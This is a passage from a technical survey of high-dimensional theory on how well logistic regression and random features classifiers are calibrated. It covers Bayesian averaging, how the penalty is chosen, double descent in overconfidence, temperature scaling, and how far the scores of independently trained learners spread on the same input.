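1. It predicts the pre-activation of each training example from the current estimates, after subtracting the influence that this same example had on them in the previous round.
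2. It compares each prediction with the label, and computes how far the label should shift the pre-activation, given how uncertain the prediction was.
3. For each weight, it adds up these shifts over all the examples and combines the total with the prior to get a new estimate and variance.

The subtraction in the first step deals with the problem from the unpenalised theory, where each example pulled the fit toward its own label. One round takes on the order of d² operations. Clarté and colleagues prove that in the limit the algorithm's output agrees with the Bayesian probability on almost every new input, not just on average.

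The output has a simple form. Let w_B be the average of the plausible weight vectors, and let 1 − r be the variance of the true pre-activation that remains once the training data are known. The Bayesian probability is then

Φ( w_B·x / √(τ² + 1 − r) ).

The two sources of uncertainty add under the square root. With ten examples per feature and τ = 0.5, the noise contributes 0.25 and the limited data about 0.085. For an input with w_B·x = 0.6, the Bayesian probability is 0.85. Treating w_B as the true weight vector would give 0.88.

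### The joint distribution and the formula for the gap

A new input x has a true pre-activation w\*·x, a Bayesian one w_B·x and a logistic one w·x. Clarté and colleagues show that the three are jointly normal with mean zero, so their variances and covariances determine how the three probabilities vary together. The variances are 1 for the true pre-activation, r for the Bayesian one and |w|² for the logistic one. The true and Bayesian pre-activations have covariance r. The logistic pre-activation has covariance |w| cos θ with each of the other two, where θ is the angle between w and w\*.

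This last equality is used below. Given the training data, w is fixed, while w\* could be any of the plausible vectors, whose average is w_B. So w·w\* equals w·w_B on average, and in high dimensions it stays close to that average.

The gap follows in two steps. Among inputs with score p, the true pre-activation is normal with mean (cos θ / |w|) · logit(p) and variance sin²θ, by the same reasoning that gave the length-and-angle formula. The label is 1 if this number plus noise of variance τ² is positive. The calibration gap at level p is therefore

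p − Φ( (cos θ / |w|) · logit(p) / √(sin²θ + τ²) ).

Here the average has an exact closed form, whereas the sigmoid needed an approximation.

Each part of the formula corresponds to a different cause. As in the length-and-angle formula, longer weights and a larger angle θ both lower the observed frequency. A penalty mainly changes the length, while the angle reflects the limited data. The noise τ² also lowers the frequency, but noisier labels lead to shorter fitted weights, so noise by itself needn't cause a gap. The formula undoes the sigmoid with logit(p) and then applies Φ, which has a different shape, so a small gap would remain even with a perfect direction and the best possible length.

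Solving a system of equations numerically gives r, |w| and θ from the ratio n/d, the noise and the penalty. Clarté and colleagues checked the gap in simulations with 300 features and ten test sets of 100,000 inputs, and the results matched the theory.

### Nearly optimal predictions, overconfident scores

With ten examples per feature, τ = 0.5 and a vanishingly small penalty, the logistic score is overconfident even though the logistic classifier is almost as accurate as the Bayesian one, which is the best possible method. The logistic classifier misclassifies 17.4 percent of new inputs, compared with 17.3 percent for the Bayesian classifier and 14.8 percent for a classifier with the true weights. Limited data therefore add 2.5 percentage points to the error rate, and using logistic regression instead of the Bayesian classifier adds only 0.1.

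These facts are compatible because the error rate depends only on the direction of the weights. For any linear classifier in this model it is

(1/π) · arccos( cos θ / √(1 + τ²) ),

which doesn't contain |w|. Solving it for the reported error rates gives the angles in the table, and the angles give the variances in the last column.

| Classifier | Test error | Angle to true weights | Calibration | Variance of true pre-activation at a given score |
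|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.148 | 0° | perfect | 0 |
| Bayesian | 0.173 | 17° | perfect | 0.085 |
| Logistic, negligible penalty | 0.174 | 17° | overconfident | 0.088 |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gap. With unlimited data, the fitted weights would have length 3.53. If weights of that length were 17 degrees off, only 85 percent of the inputs scored 0.9 would have label 1. Without a penalty, limited data also makes the weights longer, which widens the gap further.

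### The same gap against both standards

The central result of Clarté and colleagues is that the gap is the same whether the logistic score is compared with the true probability or the Bayesian one. This is because the two probabilities have the same average among inputs with a given logistic score, at every level p and for every penalty.

Among inputs with the same logistic score, the true probability and the Bayesian probability have the same average. The Bayesian probability of an input is its true probability averaged over all the weight vectors that are still possible given the training data. The score depends only on the input and the training data, so grouping inputs by score adds no information beyond what the Bayesian probability is already based on.

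But the true probability varies much more around that shared average than the Bayesian probability does. At a given score, the true pre-activation has variance sin²θ, and the Bayesian one has variance r − cos²θ. In the example, the first is about 0.088 and the second is below 0.005. At the logistic score where 85 percent of inputs have label 1, about two thirds of the inputs have a true probability between 0.73 and 0.96, and about two thirds have a Bayesian probability between 0.82 and 0.88.

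A calibrated score can therefore be wrong for most individual inputs. Replacing every logistic score in the example with its observed frequency would remove the calibration error but would not change this scatter, which is the grouping loss from the first section.

Comparing the score with the Bayesian probability shows where the scatter comes from, which the true probability alone couldn't show. Of the variance of 0.088, about 0.085 would remain for the Bayesian classifier too, because the training set is too small to determine w\*. No method could remove this part without more data or more prior knowledge. Only the remaining few thousandths come from using logistic regression. Clarté and colleagues therefore conclude that the unpenalised logistic score, though overconfident, captures the uncertainty due to limited data "rather decently". Its error is mostly in the scale, which is much easier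 to correct than the ranking of the inputs.

It is less clear how far this holds outside the model. With independent features of equal variance, the Bayesian average moderates the score by the same amount for nearly every input, so it is effectively a single linear classifier with a fixed correction. Real inputs vary in size, and so does the uncertainty about the pre-activation. The Bayesian average would therefore moderate the scores of unusual inputs more, which a function of the logistic score alone couldn't reproduce.

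### From overconfident to underconfident

As λ increases from zero, the weights get shorter and the gap shrinks. Eventually the gap becomes negative, and the classifier is underconfident.

With τ = 2, the training data become separable when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature. The gap at a score of 0.75 then approaches +0.25 as the penalty vanishes, because only half of the inputs with that score have label 1. With an enormous penalty, the gap at 0.75 approaches −0.25, because nearly all inputs score close to one half and the rare input that still reaches 0.75 is almost certain to have label 1.

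In between, the value of λ that makes the gap zero depends only mildly on the score level, as Clarté and colleagues found when they compared levels of 0.6 and 0.9 with five examples per feature. One well-chosen penalty can therefore bring the classifier close to calibration at many levels, but one has to find it without knowing the true probabilities.

### Choosing the penalty by error or by loss

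The usual way to choose a penalty is to fit the classifier with several and keep the one that gives the lowest error rate or the lowest logistic loss on held-out data. Bai and colleagues remarked that the best penalties for accuracy and for calibration may differ, and Clarté and colleagues calculate how much they differ.

In their model, the penalty with the lowest loss is usually stronger than the one with the lowest error, and for most parameter values it leaves the classifier much less overconfident. With few examples per feature, it even makes the classifier slightly underconfident. When there are many examples per feature and the labels are noisy, the order reverses, and the penalty with the lowest error gives better calibration.

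Selecting by error finds the smallest angle θ, whatever length the weights happen to have, while the logistic loss depends on both.

Clarté and colleagues found, however, that the Bayesian probabilities scatter more around a given score under the lower-loss penalty than under the one with the lowest error, and they warn that the lower-loss penalty's scores are not necessarily better for individual inputs. The scatter differs because the variance of the Bayesian pre-activation at a given score is r − cos²θ, where r doesn't depend on the penalty. The penalty with the smallest angle θ therefore has the smallest variance.

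The drawback seems minor in this setting. With τ = 0.5, the test errors under the two penalties differ by about 0.0001. At ten examples per feature, this corresponds to an increase of about 0.0004 in the variance of the pre-activation, compared with the 0.085 that no penalty can remove. Choosing the penalty by loss is probably better for anyone who wants to read the score as a probability and can't correct it afterwards.

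Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the expected loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the scores. They study penalised logistic regression on inputs drawn from two normal distributions, one per class, and show that the two errors are smallest at different values of the penalty λ. The penalty with the lowest total loss minimises neither. If the scores can be corrected after training, they propose choosing the penalty for refinement alone and then fixing the scale, which avoids trading one error against the other.

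In the two-cloud model, multiplying all the weights by the right number removes the calibration error completely and leaves the refinement error unchanged. If the inputs have unit variance within each cloud, the classifier is calibrated when |w| equals |w\*| cos θ. For true weights of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the right length is 1.6, compared with about 1.28 in the earlier illustration, which had the same true length and angle but a single normal cloud. The correct amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed, and one has to estimate it from labelled data.

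### A correct prior is not enough

A penalty also has a Bayesian meaning. If the weights come from a normal prior and the labels follow the sigmoid, then minimising the loss plus the penalty finds the most probable weight vector given the data, as long as λ matches the width of the prior. This λ might seem ideal, since it is set by the distribution that the weights actually came from.

Clarté and colleagues tested this by replacing the probit labels with labels that follow the sigmoid, so that both the prior and the curve were right. The classifier was still overconfident at a score of 0.75. Over the range of n/d they examined, the penalty with the lowest error and the penalty with the lowest loss were both stronger than the one that matches the prior. Of the three, the prior-matching penalty had the highest error and the highest calibration error, and the lowest-loss penalty had the lowest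 calibration error.

MacKay's argument for averaging still applies here, because the score from the most probable weight vector ignores the uncertainty about the weights. A stronger penalty partly compensates by shrinking the weights, which has much the same effect as moderation.

### When the sigmoid is the wrong curve

If the true log-odds are linear, the overconfidence of an unpenalised fit shrinks to zero in proportion to d/n. Clarté and colleagues reproduced this rate numerically for 10 to 10,000 examples per feature. With probit labels, τ = 2 and a score of 0.75, the gap falls at first but then settles near 0.0011. Clarté and colleagues expect a lasting gap to be the normal case, because real labels rarely follow exactly the curve that the classifier fits.

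A gap of 0.0011 is negligible in practice, and it is this small because the noise is strong. With τ = 2, about 95 percent of the true probabilities lie between 0.16 and 0.84, where the probit curve and the sigmoid almost coincide. With τ = 0.5, many inputs lie in the tails, where the curves differ more. The formula then gives a limiting gap of about +0.017 at a score of 0.75 and −0.005 at 0.99. The classifier is then overconfident below a score of about 0.937 and underconfident above it, however much data it gets.

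Changing the length of the weights can only move the crossing point, so neither a penalty nor temperature scaling can remove this gap at every level. Probit differs only mildly from the sigmoid, so little can be inferred from these numbers about data where the log-odds depend on the features in a very different way.

### Classifiers with an intercept

All these results assume that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier has no intercept. In *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, Sterzinger (2026) drops both assumptions for the case where the features are normally distributed and the labels follow the sigmoid.

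The Diaconis–Ylvisaker penalty replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and a probability chosen in advance. With a weight of 0.9 on the label and a chosen probability of 0.5, a label of 1 becomes 0.95 and a label of 0 becomes 0.05. Ordinary logistic regression on these averaged labels has a finite solution even if the original data are separable, provided no feature is a linear combination of the others and the constant. The chosen probability may vary with the features, for example if it comes from an earlier study.

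Sterzinger proves that the true and the fitted pre-activation of a new input are again jointly normal in the limit. The fitted intercept also converges, but generally not to the true intercept. The frequency of label 1 at each score can be computed from the joint distribution, and replacing the score by this frequency gives a calibrated probability. Sterzinger shows that this probability is closer on average to the true probability than any other function of the score, for squared error and a large family of similar measures. The true probabilities still scatter around it, as in the model without an intercept.

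The correction depends on the true intercept and on how strongly the features influence the label. Sterzinger estimates both using only the share of examples with label 1 and how the labels vary with the features, and these estimates converge to the true values. The proofs cover normally distributed features with any mean and, under some conditions, any correlations. For other distributions, the paper only outlines a possible proof.

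A score of 0.5 is right by symmetry when there is no intercept, but it can be wrong when the classes are unequal. Suppose, as in Sterzinger's simulations, that 20 percent of inputs have label 1, the true intercept is −1.92, and the true pre-activation has variance 2.25. Suppose also that correcting the fitted weights and intercept makes the pre-activation equal to the true one plus independent noise with variance 1. Then only about 37 percent of the inputs with a corrected score of 0.5 have label 1. Most inputs have a true pre-activation well below zero, so when the corrected one is zero, the noise has probably raised it.

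The cutoff for predicting class 1 has to move as well. In this example, label 1 is more likely only when the corrected score is above 0.70. Platt scaling can make this adjustment through its intercept, but temperature scaling can't.

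## Theory with many fitted weights: does a larger model make the score worse?

Plain logistic regression has one weight per input dimension, so a classifier with more weights also has more input dimensions, and more true weights to learn from the same data. Results about plain logistic regression therefore can't show whether overconfidence comes from the number of fitted weights or the number of input dimensions. Bai and colleagues describe a common belief that having many weights causes overconfidence, because a model with enough of them can memorise its training data. Testing this belief requires a classifier whose number of weights can grow while the inputs stay the same.

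### A random first layer

The random features model is a neural network with two layers, of which training changes only the second. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix F of random numbers, with N rows and d columns, and applies a fixed curved function φ to each of the N results:

features = φ(Fx) / √N.

The second layer is an ordinary penalised logistic regression on these N features. N can be far smaller or far larger than d, and the true weights still number d. (Two learners can also draw different matrices F, a source of spread that plain logistic regression lacks.)

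Each feature depends on only one linear combination of the inputs. If the number of features N is half the input dimension d, the features miss half of the input's directions and about half the variance of the true pre-activation. Extra features cover the missing directions, so adding weights can give the classifier more information about the same input.

The curved function makes the features hard to analyse, because they aren't normally distributed even when the inputs are. In the proportional regime, however, one can replace each feature (before the division by √N) with

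κ₁ · (linear combination of the inputs) + κ⋆ · (independent normal noise),

where the linear combination has variance 1, and get the same calibration and test error. This result is called Gaussian equivalence. For the error function, an S-shaped curve, κ₁ is about 0.65 and κ⋆ about 0.20. The classifier then behaves as if it saw N noisy linear measurements of the input.

### The interpolation threshold

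As N grows with the training set fixed, the training data eventually become linearly separable in feature space. The value of N/n at which this happens is called the interpolation threshold. Beyond it, the classifier can fit every training label.

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* that the threshold depends on the loss. With squared loss, it lies at N = n, where n equations in N unknowns become solvable. With logistic loss, a classifier only needs to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, which takes fewer features. For labels without noise, the logistic threshold is N/n = 1/2 when there are very few examples per input dimension, and lower when there are more.

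Gerace and colleagues also computed the test error with three examples per input dimension. With a penalty of only 0.0001, the error peaks at the threshold and then falls again as N grows, a pattern known as double descent. With the best penalty for each N, the error has no peak and settles at about 0.16 for very large N.

### Overconfidence peaks at the threshold

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, whose group developed the penalised theory in the previous section, then asked in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) whether calibration follows the same pattern. They used normally distributed inputs and true pre-activations with variance 1. To produce a label, they added normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the true pre-activation and applied the sigmoid to get the probability of label 1. Even somebody who knew the true weights would misclassify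 33.2 percent of inputs. They fixed n/d at 2, varied N/n, and computed the gap at a score of 0.75. Simulations with 200 input dimensions matched the theory.

The true and fitted pre-activations of a new input are again jointly normal. Let c be their correlation and s the standard deviation of the fitted one. The frequency of label 1 at score p is then

E[ σ( (c/s) · logit(p) + √(1 − c² + 0.25) · Z ) ],

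where Z is a standard normal variable. This is the length-and-angle formula with s in place of the length of the fitted weights, c in place of the cosine, and the label noise added to the variance.

With almost no penalty, the gap between a score of 0.75 and the fraction of inputs with that score that have label 1 rises to 0.25 at the interpolation threshold. Only half of these inputs have label 1, so the score carries no information about the true probability. This happens because the fitted weights grow without bound as N approaches the threshold, as they do in plain logistic regression on separable data.

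Past the threshold, the gap shrinks again as N grows, and Gaussian equivalence suggests why. Each training example has its own noise in the features, and with many features the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The classifier can therefore fit an unusual label through that example's noise, without distorting the part of the fit that depends on the input. The total effect of this fitted noise on a new input is smaller by a factor of order √(n/N).

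This improvement requires some penalty, however small. Without one, the gap at 0.75 would stay at 0.25 for every N past the threshold, because the training data remain separable. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, note the same problem in overparameterised networks trained indefinitely. Clarté and colleagues label their curve as the limit of a vanishing penalty, but they use λ = 0.0001 in their appendix. Even with a penalty this weak, the weight vector can get shorter as the data become easier to separate.

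The peak also depends on the data. In a second setting, with ten examples per input dimension and no added noise, Clarté and colleagues found no double descent in the calibration curves.

### Why this doesn't contradict the d/n law

Adding weights doesn't always make the score worse. In the random features model with n and d fixed, a classifier with many more weights than examples can be better calibrated than one near the threshold. For plain logistic regression without a penalty, the gap is proportional to d/n when d/n is small, but N equals d there, so this result alone can't establish whether the gap depends on d or N.

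The two results also cover different situations. The d/n law applies when examples greatly outnumber weights and the unpenalised loss has a minimum. The score improves with N past the threshold, where the data are separable and this loss has no minimum. Below the threshold, adding random features increases overconfidence in the main setting of Clarté and colleagues, which is the direction the law predicts.

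So the number of weights alone doesn't determine how overconfident a classifier is. A new input dimension adds a true weight to estimate, whereas a new random feature adds a noisy measurement of the same input and leaves the number of true weights unchanged. Near the threshold, the extra freedom to fit the labels does more harm than the extra measurement does good, but far beyond it the measurement can do more good than the freedom does harm.

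### Tuning the penalty removes only one of the peaks

If the penalty is chosen separately for each N to minimise the test error, that error falls steadily as N grows. However, Clarté and colleagues found that the classifier remains overconfident at a score of 0.75 for every N, and that its overconfidence still rises to a peak and then falls as N increases.

As in the previous section, choosing the penalty by error makes c as large as possible but doesn't account for the scale s, which also affects the gap. The gap can therefore grow with model size even when the error falls. Suppose a small model has c = 0.45 and s = 0.45, and a larger one has c = 0.50 and s = 0.60. The larger model makes fewer errors, but by the formula its gap at a score of 0.75 is 0.065, compared with 0.034 for the small model.

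In the main setting, choosing the penalty by the logistic loss again gave much better calibration and slightly lower accuracy. The calibration gap still didn't change steadily with N, and it crossed from overconfidence to underconfidence as the model grew. Enlarging a model and retuning the penalty by loss could therefore reverse the direction of the error.

### Averaging over the weights

Empirical Bayes averages the score over plausible weight vectors, like the Bayesian probability in the previous section. However, it assumes a sigmoid and a normal prior whose width depends on λ, and these may not match the process that produced the data.

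Empirical Bayes chooses λ by maximising the evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weight vectors according to the prior. This requires no held-out data. In the main setting, empirical Bayes gave the best calibration of all the methods, with a gap very close to zero that changed steadily with N. Its test error nearly matched that of the ordinary classifier with the penalty chosen by loss.

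The choice of λ matters at least as much to this success as the averaging. When Clarté and colleagues kept the averaging but used the λ with the lowest test error, the scores were overconfident again, and the test error differed from the ordinary classifier's by only about 0.00001.

*Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions instead of on weights. If one tunes the prior by maximising the evidence, the evidence improves steadily as the input dimension grows, while measures of predictive loss on new data can show double descent. This is only a parallel, because the paper varies the input dimension instead of the number of weights, studies regression, and doesn't measure calibration.

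The main drawback of empirical Bayes is the computation needed to sample from a distribution over N weights. The Laplace approximation avoids the sampling by fitting one weight vector as usual and treating the uncertainty around it as normally distributed, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score barely changes if the loss rises steeply around its minimum, because the covariance is then small, but it moves closer to 1/2 for inputs that depend on directions in which the loss is flat.

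For an input with fitted pre-activation z, let v be the variance of the pre-activation under this normal distribution. The new score is the average of σ(z + √v · Z). This is nearly the same as dividing z by √(1 + πv/8) before applying σ, by the approximation used for the length-and-angle formula. With v = 1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.87. The averaging always moves the score towards one half without changing the predicted class.

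The Laplace approximation helps only if the original score was overconfident. In the main setting, it improved calibration when the penalty was nearly zero or chosen by error, but worsened it when the penalty was chosen by loss. With less noise and more data, it made the classifier underconfident at large N even with almost no penalty. Clarté and colleagues conclude that the approximation is an unreliable way to control calibration.

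*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) is more favourable, but it addresses a different problem. ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear functions, can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from the training data. The paper proves that a normal approximation to the uncertainty in the weights fixes this, even if it covers only the last layer. In the random features analysis, new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A method that prevents extreme confidence far from the training data can still make the scores on such inputs too cautious.

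The Laplace results also have a weaker mathematical basis than the rest. They need the inverse Hessian at the fitted weights, and those weights depend on the same data as the Hessian. Clarté and colleagues derived a formula for this inverse heuristically and left its proof open, though the formula agreed closely with simulations at 256 input dimensions. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025) has since characterised the eigenvalues of this Hessian for normally distributed inputs and convex losses. With a penalty, however, its theorem requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which rules out random features.

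### Correcting the scale afterwards

Temperature scaling divides s by the temperature T and does not change the correlation c. In the illustration above, the larger model had c = 0.50 and s = 0.60. A temperature of about 1.4 lowers s to 0.42, and the gap at 0.75 almost disappears.

Clarté and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the gap at 0.75 was about 0.001, and the peak at the interpolation threshold was gone. Whether they chose the penalty by error or by loss made little difference. Empirical Bayes was still slightly better calibrated, but a gap of 0.001 would matter in few applications.

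In this setting, a single temperature T nearly corrects the scores at every level, because averaging a sigmoid over normal noise roughly rescales the pre-activation. The theory also assumes that T minimises the exact expected loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited validation data. With a finite validation set, the error in estimating T adds to the gap.

Temperature scaling makes both penalties about equally well calibrated, so the choice between them depends on accuracy and on how much inputs with the same score differ. Clarté and colleagues measured this difference by the variance of the Bayesian probability among inputs with the same score. After scaling, this variance was lower for the penalty chosen by error than for the one chosen by loss. It still rose near the interpolation threshold, because temperature scaling can't improve the direction of the weights.

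They therefore prefer to choose the penalty by test error and then apply temperature scaling. This gives the lowest test error of the practical methods, a very small gap and a low conditional variance, and it takes much less computation than sampling. Berta and colleagues propose a similar procedure.

Clarté and colleagues call the result accurate "both on average and point-wise", but "point-wise" refers to the Bayesian probability. The true probabilities of inputs with the same score again vary much more. In the illustration with c = 0.50, the true pre-activations of such inputs have a standard deviation of 0.87. After scaling, about two thirds of the inputs with a score of 0.75 have a true probability between 0.60 and 0.89.

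### From random features to trained networks

Gaussian equivalence extends the theory to features that aren't normally distributed, but it still assumes normally distributed inputs and sizes that grow in proportion. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) identifies a failure of the equivalence for random features with quadratic instead of proportional scaling. The labels in the model also depend on a linear function of the input, so there is no curved pattern for the curved features to capture.

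A larger limitation is that the first layer is never trained. Much of the success of neural networks comes from training the earlier layers to produce useful features. The formulas can describe a last layer fitted to fixed features from a trained network, if Gaussian equivalence holds for those features, but they don't describe how the features change when the whole network is larger.

Carrell and colleagues studied networks in which every layer is trained, and concluded that smaller models should be better calibrated. They found that calibration error is usually close to zero on the training data. On new data, it was higher by at most the gap between test error and training error. Models with a small gap should therefore have reliable scores.

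In one experiment, an image classifier learned to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 images. Early in training, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, although it misclassified more than 20 percent of them. As it fit the training labels more closely, its test error fell, but its ECE rose nearly to the level of the test error. A network that received fresh images throughout training, a million in total, kept an ECE of at most 0.05.

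This experiment varied the amount of data and the length of training, but not the number of weights at a fixed sample size, so it doesn't test the improvement past the threshold. The bound on calibration error that Carrell and colleagues observed is compatible with that improvement. Once a model fits all its training labels, its training error is zero and the bound equals its test error. If adding weights lowers the test error, as it does past the threshold in the random features model, the bound falls too.

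## Theory for several learners: how far their scores differ on the same input

The theory so far describes one classifier at a time. The third test, whether another training run would have given the same score, requires a theory of how two or more learners behave jointly on the same input. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022) provide one in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*. They study how reliable the logistic score is as a confidence measure by examining how it varies among learners.

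### The same data, different features

The K learners are random features classifiers like those in the previous section. All of them fit the same n labelled examples with the logistic loss and the same penalty. They differ only in the first layer, where learner k has its own random matrix F_k.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, distinguish three kinds of disagreement between two learners. It is "shared-sample" if the learners have the same training data but different random features, "shared-weight" if they have the same features but different training data, and "independent" if both differ. Loureiro and colleagues study the shared-sample kind, so their spread leaves out any variation that would come from collecting a new training set.

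Let ν be the true pre-activation of an input, and ρ its variance across inputs. In the classification results, the labels have no noise, so the label is 1 whenever ν is positive. The true probability that the label is 1 is therefore either 0 or 1 for every input, and no logistic score can equal it exactly. A learner's mistakes all come from limited data and from features that miss part of the input.

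### Three numbers for any number of learners

Write μ_k for the pre-activation that learner k gives to a new input. Loureiro and colleagues prove that in the proportional regime ν, μ₁, …, μ_K are jointly normal with mean zero. The learners are fixed here, and the randomness comes from the choice of input. Besides ρ, three numbers describe the whole distribution:

- m, the covariance of ν with each μ_k, which measures how much a learner has picked up of the target;
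- q₀, the variance of each μ_k, which measures the size of a learner's pre-activations;
- q₁, the covariance of μ_j and μ_k for two different learners, which measures their overlap.

The single-learner theory already contained m and q₀ in another form, since the correlation c of the previous section is m/√(ρq₀) and the standard deviation s is √q₀. The only new quantity is q₁, which is the same for every pair of learners because they are statistically interchangeable.

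The theorem lets us split each pre-activation into three independent normal parts:

μ_k = (m/ρ) · ν + A + B_k.

The first part follows the target and has variance m²/ρ. The second, A, is an error that all the learners share, with variance q₁ − m²/ρ. The third, B_k, is an error specific to learner k, with variance q₀ − q₁. Two learners' scores on the same input differ only because of B₁ and B₂, but whether those scores are too extreme also depends on A.

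Two trained learners and a set of unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate q₀ and q₁ by averaging μ₁² and μ₁μ₂ over the inputs. Estimating m also requires labels, because m depends on ν.

### How training determines the three numbers

The theorem gives m, q₀ and q₁ as the solution of a set of equations that one solves by repeated substitution. The starting point is the equation from the unpenalised theory for how each training example pulls the fit toward its own label,

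t = ω − v (σ(t) − y),

where ω is what the example's pre-activation would have been without its own pull, and v takes the place of λ₀. The pull is y − σ(t).

The first group of equations starts from a guess for m, q₀ and v and gives three averages over the training examples: the squared pull, how strongly the pull lines up with the target, and how fast the pull changes with ω. The second group computes new values of m, q₀ and v from these averages, the penalty and the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. Both steps are repeated until the values stop changing.

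None of these six equations contains q₁. They are the equations for a single learner, and they settle its calibration before the second learner enters. Two more equations then give the overlap. The first averages the product of the pulls that the same example exerts on two learners, and the second, for ρ = 1, is

q₁ = m² (1 + q̂₁/m̂²),

where q̂₁ is the average product of the pulls and m̂ their alignment with the target, both multiplied by constants that depend on n, d and N. The first term is the overlap that two learners have because both follow the target. The second is the variance of A. An example that is hard for one learner tends to be hard for the other, so it pulls both fits the same way, and whatever is accidental about that example ends up in both.

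### The joint distribution of two scores

To get from pre-activations to scores s₁ and s₂, we change variables. With z₁ = logit(s₁) and z₂ = logit(s₂), the joint density of the scores is

exp( −(q₀z₁² − 2q₁z₁z₂ + q₀z₂²) / (2(q₀² − q₁²)) ) / ( 2π √(q₀² − q₁²) · s₁(1 − s₁) · s₂(1 − s₂) ).

The last four factors account for how the sigmoid stretches the scale, and the rest of the expression is the normal density of the two pre-activations. A score interval of width 0.001 covers 0.004 units of pre-activation at a score of 0.5, but about 0.1 units at 0.99.

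The distribution of one score given the other is easier to read. If the first learner's pre-activation is z, the second learner's is normal with

mean (q₁/q₀) · z and variance q₀ − q₁²/q₀.

With the illustrative values q₀ = 4 and q₁ = 3.6 (round numbers, not solutions of the equations), the mean is 0.9z and the standard deviation is 0.87. If one learner gives a score of 0.9, z is 2.20, and the other learner's pre-activation lies between 1.11 and 2.85 with a probability of about two thirds. This range corresponds to scores between about 0.75 and 0.95.

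| Score of the first learner | Median score of the second | Range of the second, two times in three | Chance that the second predicts the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.78 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 0.993 | below 0.001% |

The second learner's median score is always closer to one half than the first learner's score. When the first learner gives an input a high score, part of that score probably comes from its own error B₁, which the second learner doesn't repeat. The same is true with the roles reversed.

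A user who reads a score of 0.9 as a probability would be wrong to expect the same score from a retrained learner, even though the original and retrained learners almost always predict the same class for such an input. This spread in scores matters most to someone who uses the score itself, for instance to set a price, or who acts at a threshold near it. Someone who needs only the predicted class can ignore the spread unless the score is near one half.

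### How often two learners predict different classes

Two learners predict different classes when μ₁ and μ₂ have opposite signs. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like the components of a randomly oriented arrow along two fixed directions in the plane, with an angle of arccos(r) between them. The components have opposite signs when the arrow falls into one of two wedges, and each wedge is exactly as wide as that angle. Two such wedges out of a full circle give

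disagreement rate = (1/π) · arccos(q₁/q₀).

For q₁/q₀ = 0.9 the angle is about 26 degrees, and the learners disagree on 14 percent of inputs. Most of these inputs have scores near one half.

The disagreement rate depends only on the ratio q₁/q₀, while the spread of the scores also depends on their scale. If we apply a temperature of 2 to both learners, q₀ drops to 1 and q₁ to 0.9. When the first learner gives a score of 0.5, the second's score is now usually between 0.39 and 0.61, instead of between 0.29 and 0.71, but the learners still disagree on the same 14 percent of inputs. The spread can therefore be small simply because the scores are close to one half.

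### Larger learners agree more

Loureiro and colleagues solved the equations for two training examples per input dimension (n/d = 2), a penalty of 0.0001 and ρ = 1, with the error function as the nonlinear function in the first layer. They also ran a thousand simulations, and the average results matched the theory.

They show the joint density of two scores for N/n of about 0.13, where there are roughly a quarter as many features as input dimensions. Each learner therefore uses a different quarter of the input's directions.

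The disagreement rate falls as N grows. The values of m, q₀, q₁ and the ratio q₁/q₀ all have a visible kink at the interpolation threshold. Loureiro and colleagues conclude that having many weights makes learners agree, "therefore suppressing uncertainty".

Agreement between the learners shows that B_k is small relative to the whole pre-activation, but it gives no information about A. A user deciding whether to trust a score of 0.9 has to consider both.

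### Why spread doesn't settle calibration

To see what the spread leaves out, we can compute the calibration curve in the same model. For labels without noise, the length-and-angle formula gives the frequency of label 1 at score p as

Φ( (m/q₀) · logit(p) / √(ρ − m²/q₀) ).

This frequency doesn't depend on q₁. Two situations can therefore have the same joint distribution of scores but very different calibration. In the table, q₀ = 4, q₁ = 3.6 and ρ = 1 are fixed, and only m varies. The values are again illustrations, chosen to be possible covariances and not computed from the equations.

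| | m = 0.8 | m = 1.5 | m = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the target | 0.64 | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| Variance from the shared error A | 2.96 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Variance from a learner's own error B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Frequency of label 1 at score 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Error rate of one learner | 37% | 23% | 14% |

With m = 0.8 the learners are badly overconfident. With m = 1.5 they are within 0.02 of perfect calibration at every level, and with m = 1.8 they are underconfident. Retraining the classifier a hundred times and comparing the scores, without looking at labels, would give the same results in all three cases.

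Calibration also does little to limit how far the learners' scores differ on the same input. If we keep q₀ = 4 and m = 1.5 but lower q₁ to 2.4, each learner has the same calibration curve as before, and 89 percent of the inputs it scores at 0.9 still have label 1. But two learners now disagree on 30 percent of inputs. The same thing happened in the first section's example, where each learner kept one of two features at random, but here it happens in a model of ordinary training.

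In the actual model, the ratios n/d and N/n, the penalty and the curved function determine m, q₀ and q₁, so changing one of these settings may well move spread and calibration together. A user who compared many models from the same family might find that stable scores are usually better calibrated. The formula only rules out inferring calibration from spread, or spread from calibration, without knowing m.

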